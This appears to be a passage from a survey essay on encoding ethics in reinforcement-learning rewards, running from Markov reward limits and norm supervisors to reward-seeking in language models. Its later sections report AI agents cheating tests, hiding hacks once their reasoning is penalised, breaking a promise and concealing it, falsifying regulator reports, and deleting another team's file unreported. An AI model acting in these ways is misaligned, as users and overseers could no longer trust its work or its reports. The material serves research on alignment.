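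Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024, and a robot that learns from a table has to learn about each state separately. A robot that had to obey every conceivable norm would need its whole history in the state. It would then never be in the same state twice, and could not apply what it had learned unless somebody grouped histories that were morally alike. Arnold and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot split states or group histories by itself. The care home example needs only one extra fact, but the designer has to know the norm about disturbing residents to realise which fact to add.

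### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

David Abel, who had proposed RL as a framework for ethics in 2016, later studied this limit more generally. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They studied three ways to describe a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of events. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

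One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. A similar problem arises with fairness. Suppose that two patients each ask a care robot for an extra visit, and that the robot may visit both or neither but must treat them alike. The state records only which patient is asking. Let *a* be the reward for visiting the first patient, let *b* be the reward for visiting the second, and let refusing earn 0. The totals are:

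visit both: a + b

visit only the first: a

visit only the second: b

visit neither: 0

Visiting both must be better than visiting only the first, so *b* has to be positive. Visiting neither must be better than visiting only the second, so *b* has to be negative. No reward satisfies both conditions. As in the corridor, the designer can solve the problem by adding to the state how the robot treated the first patient.

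This limit doesn't apply if the designer can name a single best policy, because a reward of 1 for each action that follows it and 0 for any other action will make it the best. For example, the designer could decide that the robot should visit both patients. The problem arises when the designer wants to allow several policies but forbid mixtures of them, or wants the reward to rank the bad policies correctly too.

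Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires a complete model of the environment. This matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which care home a robot will work in may be unable to write one reward for all of them.

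The researchers tested how common the problem is by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and sets of very different policies were the hardest to express. But random sets are not a sample of human norms, so these results do not show how often a designer would meet the problem in practice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three kinds of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

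### Adding up values

Another objection is that a reward function reduces all values to a single number. Duties, harms and virtues seem to be different kinds of things, and it is not obvious that a lie and a broken arm can be measured in the same unit. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) found that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks they examined for constraining AI all involve several factors that may conflict. Utility functions can represent these frameworks, but Vamplew and colleagues argued that an aligned agent should treat the factors as multiple objectives. Vamplew and Foale (2021) made a similar argument against the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

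A weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose that a robot can watch a frail resident constantly, which scores 10 for safety and 0 for privacy, or never, which scores 0 and 10. It can also check on her every hour, which scores 4 for each. If *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − w is the weight on privacy, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either 10w or 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so no choice of weights leads to hourly checks. (Watching her on alternate days would average 5 for each value, but on any given day she would have no privacy or no protection.)

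A designer who instead wanted to maximize the lower of the two scores each day would choose hourly checks, where the lower score is 4. That lower score is also a single number, so the problem comes from adding the values with fixed weights, not from reducing them to one number. A designer could reward hourly checks directly, but would then have to work out the compromise before training the robot.

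### Unsure which moral theory is right

People also disagree about which moral theory should settle such conflicts. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents that divide their confidence among several theories. Unlike the agent in "Cake or Death", which was unsure of the one true ethical function but could learn it by asking, these agents have nobody who can tell them which theory is right, and the theories may score actions on scales that can't be compared.

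Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results. Ecoffet and Lehman tested alternatives to this method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing. The table gives the scores when there are ten people on the main track.

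| Theory | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Utilitarianism here counts everyone who comes to harm. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm the agent causes, and treats pushing a man in front of a trolley as much worse than switching the trolley to another track.

If each theory has a credence of 0.5, the weighted sums are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for switching and −5 for doing nothing, so the agent switches tracks. If all the deontological scores are multiplied by 10, they keep the same order and proportions, but the weighted sums become −20.5, −6 and −5. The agent now does nothing, so its choice depends on the arbitrary units in which each theory is scored.

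Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units. One of their methods, variance voting, subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Treating this as the agent's only decision, the votes are:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
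| Utilitarianism | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The agent switches tracks, and multiplying either theory's scores by 10 makes no difference. Under both theories, switching is much better than the worst action, though it is not the best.

In their other method, Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and casts votes from a fixed budget for the outcome that theory favors. In the experiments, the learner for the theory with the higher credence outvoted the other, and the agent almost never chose the compromise, which was to switch tracks. With variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the two credences were fairly close.

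But variance voting has a flaw, because an option that no theory would choose can change the agent's decision. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* shows this with a simpler trolley problem, in which the agent can do nothing or switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. The paper then adds a "doomsday" button that harms a huge number of people. The button scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, so neither theory would choose it, but it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, which weakens the utilitarian vote. With ten people on the main track, utilitarianism prefers switching by 9 points, but dividing by a standard deviation of about 139 reduces this to a vote of 0.06. Deontology prefers doing nothing by 1 point, which becomes 0.22, so the agent does nothing and the trolley hits the ten people.

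A better voting rule might avoid this case, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. A deterministic voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

Variance voting also leads the agent to act as if it were maximising a single reward, once the standard deviations settle during training. Each theory's weight in that reward is its credence divided by its standard deviation. The method gives a principled way to choose the weights, but people still have to choose the credences and write a reward function for each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman tried it only on small grids and left more realistic settings to future work.

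### Degrees of goodness and kinds of reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which normative concepts, such as "good", "right" and "reason", a reward can represent. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that examines these concepts in morality and elsewhere.

A reward is more like a degree of goodness than a judgment of right or wrong. But Knoks and Slavkovik suggest we can call an action right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total moral reward. An action with a negative reward can therefore be right. Waking a resident in the middle of the night is bad in itself, but it is right if her room is on fire.

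They also consider whether a reward could represent a reason for or against an action, and see two problems. There are usually several reasons on each side, but the agent receives only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, which it may not be possible to add together. The pleasure of smoking a cigarette is a reason to smoke it and the harm to your health is a reason not to, but an agent can't learn either reason from a single reward of −3.

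The main example is a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning on the way. Saving the child is clearly right. But the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though the child's life outweighs it, and this explains why the person should apologise to the friend afterwards.

The importance of a kind of reason can also change with the situation. If the child has only grazed her knee, and the friend is waiting for an urgent delivery of insulin, keeping the promise matters more. An agent that always ranks children's welfare above promises would get this wrong. The objection is weaker against reward in general, because the designer could make the penalty for breaking a promise depend on what the friend stands to lose, as long as the state records this. The designer would still have to know how the importance of promises varies, and a theory of reward does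 not provide that knowledge.

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three proposals. The table summarises their verdicts.

| Proposal | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Abel, MacGlashan and Littman's agent, which is unsure what is ethical | It has a separate ethical function, so we can ask whether its behaviour is moral | It learns only one of the moral policies, is moral only incidentally, and has no other goal |
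| Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man, which learns not to eat ghosts | It has an ordinary task as well as an ethical constraint | Its learned reward mixes the two, so there is no separate moral standard |
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' agents with ranked values | They have several moral rewards, which leaves room for different kinds of reasons | The ranking never changes, and the task counts as a moral value |

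They consider the ranked values the closest match to moral philosophy. But they object that if the task ranks above even one moral value, training will sometimes teach the agent to sacrifice that value to complete the task. A designer can avoid this by always putting the task last, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues did in their experiment with the car. Replacing the fixed ranking is harder, because the designer would need another way to decide which value matters more in each situation.

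### When right conduct is enough

A supporter of ethical rewards could reply that a reward only has to produce the right behaviour. Abel and colleagues suggest thinking of reward as a way to get the agent to do what the designer has already decided it should do, so the reward does not have to resemble the designer's own understanding of the task. The owner of the vase wants it to stay in one piece, and does not mind if the robot avoids it only because a reward of 9 is higher than a reward of 8.

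This reply is convincing for a narrow job in which the designer can check what the robot does, but less so when people need to understand or correct a decision. Suppose a robot enters a bedroom at night because it has mistaken a coat on the floor for a fallen person. A carer who wants to prevent this needs to know that the robot misidentified the coat, and she cannot learn that from a table of expected rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik add that if a person tells us they served us a vegan lunch because they believed it was right, we may be satisfied, but we would be less willing to trust a machine that gave the same answer.

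Reasons can also affect what the right behaviour is. Someone who breaks a promise should apologise. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after someone has violated another obligation. A designer could reward the robot for apologising, but would have to record the broken promise in the state and make sure that breaking a promise and then apologising never earned more reward than keeping it. Several researchers have instead tried to combine RL with explicit norms or reasons.

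### Norms written in logic

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues leave the agent's reward unchanged and add a supervisor, a program that checks each action against a set of written norms. The supervisor intervenes only when the agent is about to break a norm. If every available action breaks one, it looks for the least bad action. It also records each violation so that people can find out what happened.

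The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception or a stronger rule can defeat a rule. Separate rules define what counts as what. For instance, taking something from a shop without paying might count as stealing, so the norm against stealing does not need to mention shops.

The researchers tested the supervisor on Pac-Man. They used the earlier study's ban on eating ghosts, which they call "vegan", and a "vegetarian" version that lets Pac-Man eat only one of the ghosts. They also tried norms that made the game harder to win, norms with explicit permissions, and a contrary-to-duty obligation. A designer can give the supervisor the vegan rule directly and change it later without retraining the agent, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues' agent had to learn the rule from demonstrations.

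The supervisor did not prevent every violation, because it considers one action at a time and can let Pac-Man run into a dead end where every possible action breaks a norm. The researchers used the records of violations to write additional norms that would keep him out of such situations.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor that uses a different kind of logic program, and reports a test over 1,000 games, all from the same starting position, with an agent that had trained on 250. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld used the supervisor during training to punish the agent for violations, so that it could learn to plan ahead. But this agent learned with a table, and the ordinary game has too many states for that, so Neufeld had to use a miniature version with a single ghost.

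### Penalties for breaking norms

Logic can also help a designer write the reward. The restraining bolt, a method named after a device that controls droids in Star Wars, gives an agent extra reward for satisfying logical formulas about events over time. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) changes the method to penalise violations instead.

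The reason for the change is that many norms are conditional. For example, a car must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In ordinary logic, the car satisfies this rule whenever the crossing is empty. Suppose it earns 1 point for every step on which it satisfies the rule, and 50 points for reaching its destination, which ends the trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving around empty streets forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the car will never arrive. If the car instead loses points for failing to stop, it gains nothing by driving around.

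AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by two of the researchers, describes a further improvement in which the designer ranks the norms. The method treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates how large the penalties must be. An agent that learns the best policy will then break the norms as little as possible, giving priority to those with the highest rank. The method resembles Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method for ranking values, but it can also handle deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a driver who should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind may have to slow down when the car behind gets too close.

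The researchers tested this on a grid where an agent collects resources and delivers them. In one test, the agent had to reach a market by a deadline and stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline taking priority. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area, so the agent crossed it once. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another dangerous area, but it took the safe route. A numerical penalty can therefore express complicated norms, if someone has first stated them in logic and the agent has access to the relevant history.

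### Pinocchio and his advisers

People can agree on a norm and still disagree about when it applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a system for this situation. Pinocchio is an RL agent that does whatever earns a reward, and a group of software advisers plays Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. Each adviser represents someone with a stake in the agent's behaviour, such as its user, its manufacturer or the police.

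The advisers make arguments that can defeat one another. In a taxi, for example, an adviser for the passenger might argue that the ban on speeding does not apply because of a medical emergency, and an adviser for the police might reply that an ambulance has already arrived. A program works out which arguments survive and whether the agent has violated a norm. The agent then learns from this verdict as well as from the reward for its task, and gives the norms priority over the task.

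Somebody has to supply the arguments. Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts exceptions to a norm from data about how people behave, but the norm itself has to be given to it. Alcaraz also identified a problem called norm avoidance, in which the agent makes a norm stop applying instead of obeying it. For example, an autonomous taxi that may speed when its passenger is ill could learn to make passengers ill by driving roughly, so that it can speed.

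Alcaraz tested the parts of the system separately: the agent on driving a simulated taxi in a few small environments, the algorithm on standard datasets, and the remedies for norm avoidance on a collection of small MDPs. These tests are a reasonable start, but they do not show whether the advisers could respond quickly enough in real traffic or whether real passengers and police officers would accept their arguments.

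### Reasons that a judge can correct

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that works out its obligations from reasons. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge whom it could accidentally push into the water, and others who have fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

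The agent uses default rules, which link a fact to an obligation. If somebody is in the water, the agent should rescue them, and if somebody is on the bridge, it should not push them off. The rules are ranked, and when the agent cannot follow both, it should follow the higher-ranked one. Because the rules are about facts, they apply in any situation where the same facts hold.

The agent learns the rules from a moral judge, which could be a group of people affected by the system. Suppose the agent walks past a drowning person because it has no rule about people in the water. A designer who relied on reward alone would penalize it and hope it worked out why. The judge instead tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds this rule. The judge can correct the agent's priorities in the same way.

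This design still uses reward. A safety mechanism can block any move that would push someone off the bridge, but the agent has to learn through RL how to carry out a rescue. Dargasz lists finding the right reward for turning obligations into behaviour as future work.

Dargasz's prototype learned to recognise its obligations and act on them, and she compared it with an agent that used multi-objective RL. Both worked in small simulated worlds, and the judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments did not test how the agent would learn from people who hesitate or disagree. Dargasz also discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A ranking that puts rescue first would have the agent push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, but it may matter a great deal whether the rescue has a 90% or a 5% chance of success. An expected reward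 represents this kind of difference well.

### Virtue as a lasting habit

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise both rules and rewards from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which puts character first. They argue that rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations and do not give an agent lasting habits, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages the agent to exploit it. They want an agent to have dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when its incentives or the people around it change.

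Researchers could therefore train an agent to be honest, then make lying more profitable or give the agent new partners, and test whether it stays honest. Ghasemi and Crowley propose several ways to develop such agents, including learning from imperfect role models, but their paper is a research agenda with no new experiments.

One of the methods they recommend, affinity-based RL, already exists. The designer writes down how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and the agent loses reward for departing from this pattern:

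objective = expected reward − λ × average squared difference from the pattern

In earlier experiments, researchers tried this in a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border official. As λ increased, the agent chose the honest action more often.

A calculation shows how stable this honesty would be. Suppose that an official can be honest or take a bribe worth *g*, and that the virtuous pattern is to be honest 90% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the agent is honest, its objective is (1 − p) × g − λ(p − 0.9)², which is highest at

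p = 0.9 − g/(2λ)

as long as this is not negative. With λ at 5, a bribe of 1 reduces the agent's honesty to 80%, a bribe of 4 reduces it to 50%, and a bribe of 9 makes it completely corrupt. The agent has a tendency to be honest, but the tendency has a price.

Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether all ethical guidance in RL must eventually become a single number, and suggest that this may be a structural limit of standard RL. Their own design avoids this in one place, where a "deontic guard" removes the actions that break non-negotiable rules before the agent compares any rewards. The guard would stop the official from taking a bribe of any size, as long as someone had written a rule against bribes.

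## Whether training on reward instils the intended value

A reward can describe a value correctly and still teach the agent something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. The reward was correct, and nobody could have told from the agent's score that it was not looking for the coin.

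The household robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that the vase stood on a blue rug in every room where the robot trained. A robot that learned to avoid vases and one that learned to avoid blue rugs would both earn 9 on every trip, so more training in these rooms would not correct the second robot. In a house with bare floors, it would break the vase. The designer can help by moving the vase off the rug in some of the training rooms. If she does this in one room in 50, a robot that avoids only rugs earns 8 instead of 9 in that room and loses an average of 0.02 per trip, so training pushes it only weakly towards avoiding vases.

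The designer has to check whether the reward describes the value, and then whether the agent has acquired that value or only a habit that earns high reward. Most of the evidence on the second question comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them heavily with RL, and researchers can put them in a new situation just by changing the input text.

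### Moral rewards in simple games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model on explicit moral rewards instead of human ratings. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. A player always earns more in a given round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

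One reward was deontological. The model lost points for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received nothing. The other reward was utilitarian, and was the sum of both players' payoffs. The table shows this reward for one typical set of payoffs.

| Model | Partner | Model's payoff | Partner's payoff | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
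| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A model that maximises the utilitarian reward always cooperates, even with a partner who exploits it in every round. Cooperating gives a reward of 6 rather than 4 if the partner cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the partner defects. The deontological reward penalises exploiting a cooperative partner, but if the partner has just defected, the reward is 0 whether the model cooperates or defects, so the model may do either.

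Tennant and colleagues found that the model could learn moral strategies from these rewards, and that moral training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the strategies also carried over to other two-player games with a small table of payoffs. This is encouraging, because memorised answers to one game would not have carried over. But a habit of picking the cooperative-looking option would also do well in many such games. A harder test is a game in which the total payoff is highest when both players defect, because a model that had learned to maximise the total would then defect rather than keep picking the cooperative-looking option out of habit.

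*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models without this sort of training in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Even when the text made the moral stakes explicit, the models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would have left them worse off.

An earlier benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023), consists of 134 text adventure games with harmful and power-seeking choices labelled. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, though they could reduce it by steering the agents. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report the criticism that the benchmark lacks a philosophical justification for its definitions of disutility and power-seeking. An agent could therefore get a good ethical score on these games by learning a questionable definition.

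### Cheating in current models

Outside such games, developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well. For example, they write the expected test answers into a program or play down problems with their work.

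Some models hack their reward far more often than others. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Its test of reward hacking uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

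In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. The agent did free up the space, so Amodei and colleagues would probably call the deletion a negative side effect. The tracker's rates therefore seem to cover more than one kind of failure.

Cheating is difficult to measure because both human inspectors and the language models used as judges make mistakes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. Efroni also uses the shortcuts to study whether a written warning prevents only the tricks it describes or others too.

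A cheating rate of 0.8% is good for the model's users, but we cannot tell from it whether the model has learned to do the task properly or to do whatever it predicts the test will reward.

### Following the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to distinguish between these two explanations. They call the process that scores a model's output its grader, and a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The agent that ran to the right was not reward-seeking, because it did not represent a grader. A model that hacks its reward need not be reward-seeking either, since it could have learned one narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped.

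Reward-seeking is harder to train away than the robot's habit of avoiding rugs. The designer can move the vase off the rug, so that a robot with that habit earns less reward. But a model that correctly works out what each grader wants earns full reward in every environment, so it never earns less than a model with the right values.

The researchers' solution was to change the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though certain claims were true. One copy might read that OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code and that its leadership favours double ones, while a second copy would read the opposite. If the first copy then used single quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the model would be favouring the grader's preference over the leadership's by 50 percentage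 points.

Both preferences have to appear in the documents. In early trials that included only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Putting the preferences in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. When the researchers tried it, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

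To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers put this down to weak training and to the original model already favouring the grader.

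They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or the law. This increase was clear on two of the main tests and uncertain on the other two. The model's behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to everything it read.

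### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty, because quotation marks have no moral importance. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish its coding task without it. Some copies of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. The first two columns of figures show how often the model broke its promise. The last column compares the odds, meaning the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it.

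| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail it if it did not finish. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and did not tell the user. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

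The 87% was close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents. The model was therefore already dishonest, and the documents made it behave honestly, but mainly when they said that honesty would be rewarded. Someone who tested only the copy that had read those documents would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

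Models that had learned to cheat were more sensitive to the grader in the coding-style tests. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 15 points in the reward-hacking version and 2 in the original. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier findings that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, narrows the gap between what the instructions ask for and what the grader rewards, so that a model learning the shortcut does not also learn to disobey.

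These experiments are the best available evidence that RL can produce good behaviour for the wrong reason. They tested checkpoints without safety training on coding and a few scenarios about honesty, so the percentages do not describe the finished o3. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, for the effect to develop, but one replication is not enough to tell.

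Something similar seems to happen in newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping the model to score well.

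### Penalising what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a designer might hope to catch bad intentions there and penalise them. Google's experience is a reason not to do this. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written thoughts as well as its answers.

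During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that pressure from the grader caused the drop in mentions.

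Suppose the model started with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent, and the total rose by the same 26%. It would finish with 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would fall only from about 89 to about 80, while silent ones would roughly quadruple.

The penalty applied only to a sign of the wrongdoing. In the same way, the can-collecting robot that loses reward when people yell at it has an incentive to stay out of earshot. The damage is greater with a language model, because its written reasoning is one of the few places where a person could have noticed the problem.

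### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

An ethical reward competes with everything else that training happens to encourage. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for one step of training,

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers that become more likely also tend to show the trait.

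In this invented example, flattery does not affect the reward, and a training step makes every correct answer 20% more likely and every wrong answer 20% less likely.

| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and correct | 30% | 36% |
| Flattering and wrong | 20% | 16% |
| Plain and correct | 20% | 24% |
| Plain and wrong | 30% | 24% |

The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 52% only because they were more often correct to begin with. If flattery had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, the covariance between flattery and correctness would have been 0 and the share of flattering answers would not have changed.

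RL can also strengthen a model's habit of thinking about the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to make models rely more on working out what the grader will reward, because this strategy scores well in many environments. If 10,000 training steps cover ten kinds of task equally, a trick that works for one kind of task can develop over only 1,000 steps, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can develop over all 10,000.

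More varied training is the obvious way to correct a robot that has learned about rugs instead of vases, but in a model that can reason about its grader, it may strengthen the habit of seeking reward, which succeeds in every task. Varied training could also strengthen honesty if every grader rewarded it. But a reward-seeking model gains an advantage over an honest one if lying earns more reward in even one environment and the model can tell that it does.

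### Training for good conduct

RL can also make models behave better in situations they did not train on. In 2026, OpenAI trained models in realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate the main results with open models and environments.

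Samyani and Jozdien trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts per prompt. The model improved on beneficial traits in subjects left out of training and on separate alignment tests. It also better resisted prompts meant to push it into a harmful persona. These results are stronger evidence that training instilled the intended values than a high training score would be. But two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

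This result does not show that GPT-OSS-20B now values honesty for its own sake, because a model that had learned to guess which answer an honesty test rewards would also improve in new subjects. To help distinguish these possibilities, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to give the trained model documents saying that its grader rewards deception, and see whether it stays honest.

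Other methods work without a reward. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When they trained one to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas almost disappeared, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on examples that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

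A model can learn from stories and documents by predicting their text, without a grader scoring its conduct. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mostly on explanation, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It gives the model reasons, which Knoks and Slavkovik found missing from a single reward. It is hard to tell from the model's behaviour whether it acts for those reasons, and their effect may be limited. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

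The two kinds of training can also work against each other. A developer may teach a model good reasons from documents and then reward it for passing tests in thousands of coding tasks. If breaking a promise helps the model pass, the second stage will reward it for breaking promises, which the first stage taught it to avoid.

### What applies to robots and cars

The agent that ran past its coin was not a language model, and its mistake is the one that robots and cars are most likely to share. If almost all the pedestrians in a car's training data were at crossings, the car might learn to slow down for crossings rather than for pedestrians. It would still score well on new scenes in which the pedestrians were at crossings. To find out what it had learned, researchers would have to test it on scenes in which a child runs out between parked cars or a crossing is empty.

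Reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense is less of a worry for these machines, because it requires an agent that can represent its grader, and a Q-learning table has no representation of a designer or a test. Such an agent can still learn to behave differently when someone is watching, because all it needs is a cue that predicts the penalty. An example is the gridworld where stepping on a certain square was penalised only when the supervisor was present.

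The difference is shrinking as developers put language models into robots. ElliQ already uses them for conversation, and Google's Gemini models control robots that move. Such a robot could keep habits its model learned in coding tasks, but nobody can infer from the 87% figure how often it would deceive a patient. A designer also cannot teach reasons to a small driving policy that does not process language. The larger models that could follow an explanation may be too slow to drive, so Huang and colleagues used theirs only during training.

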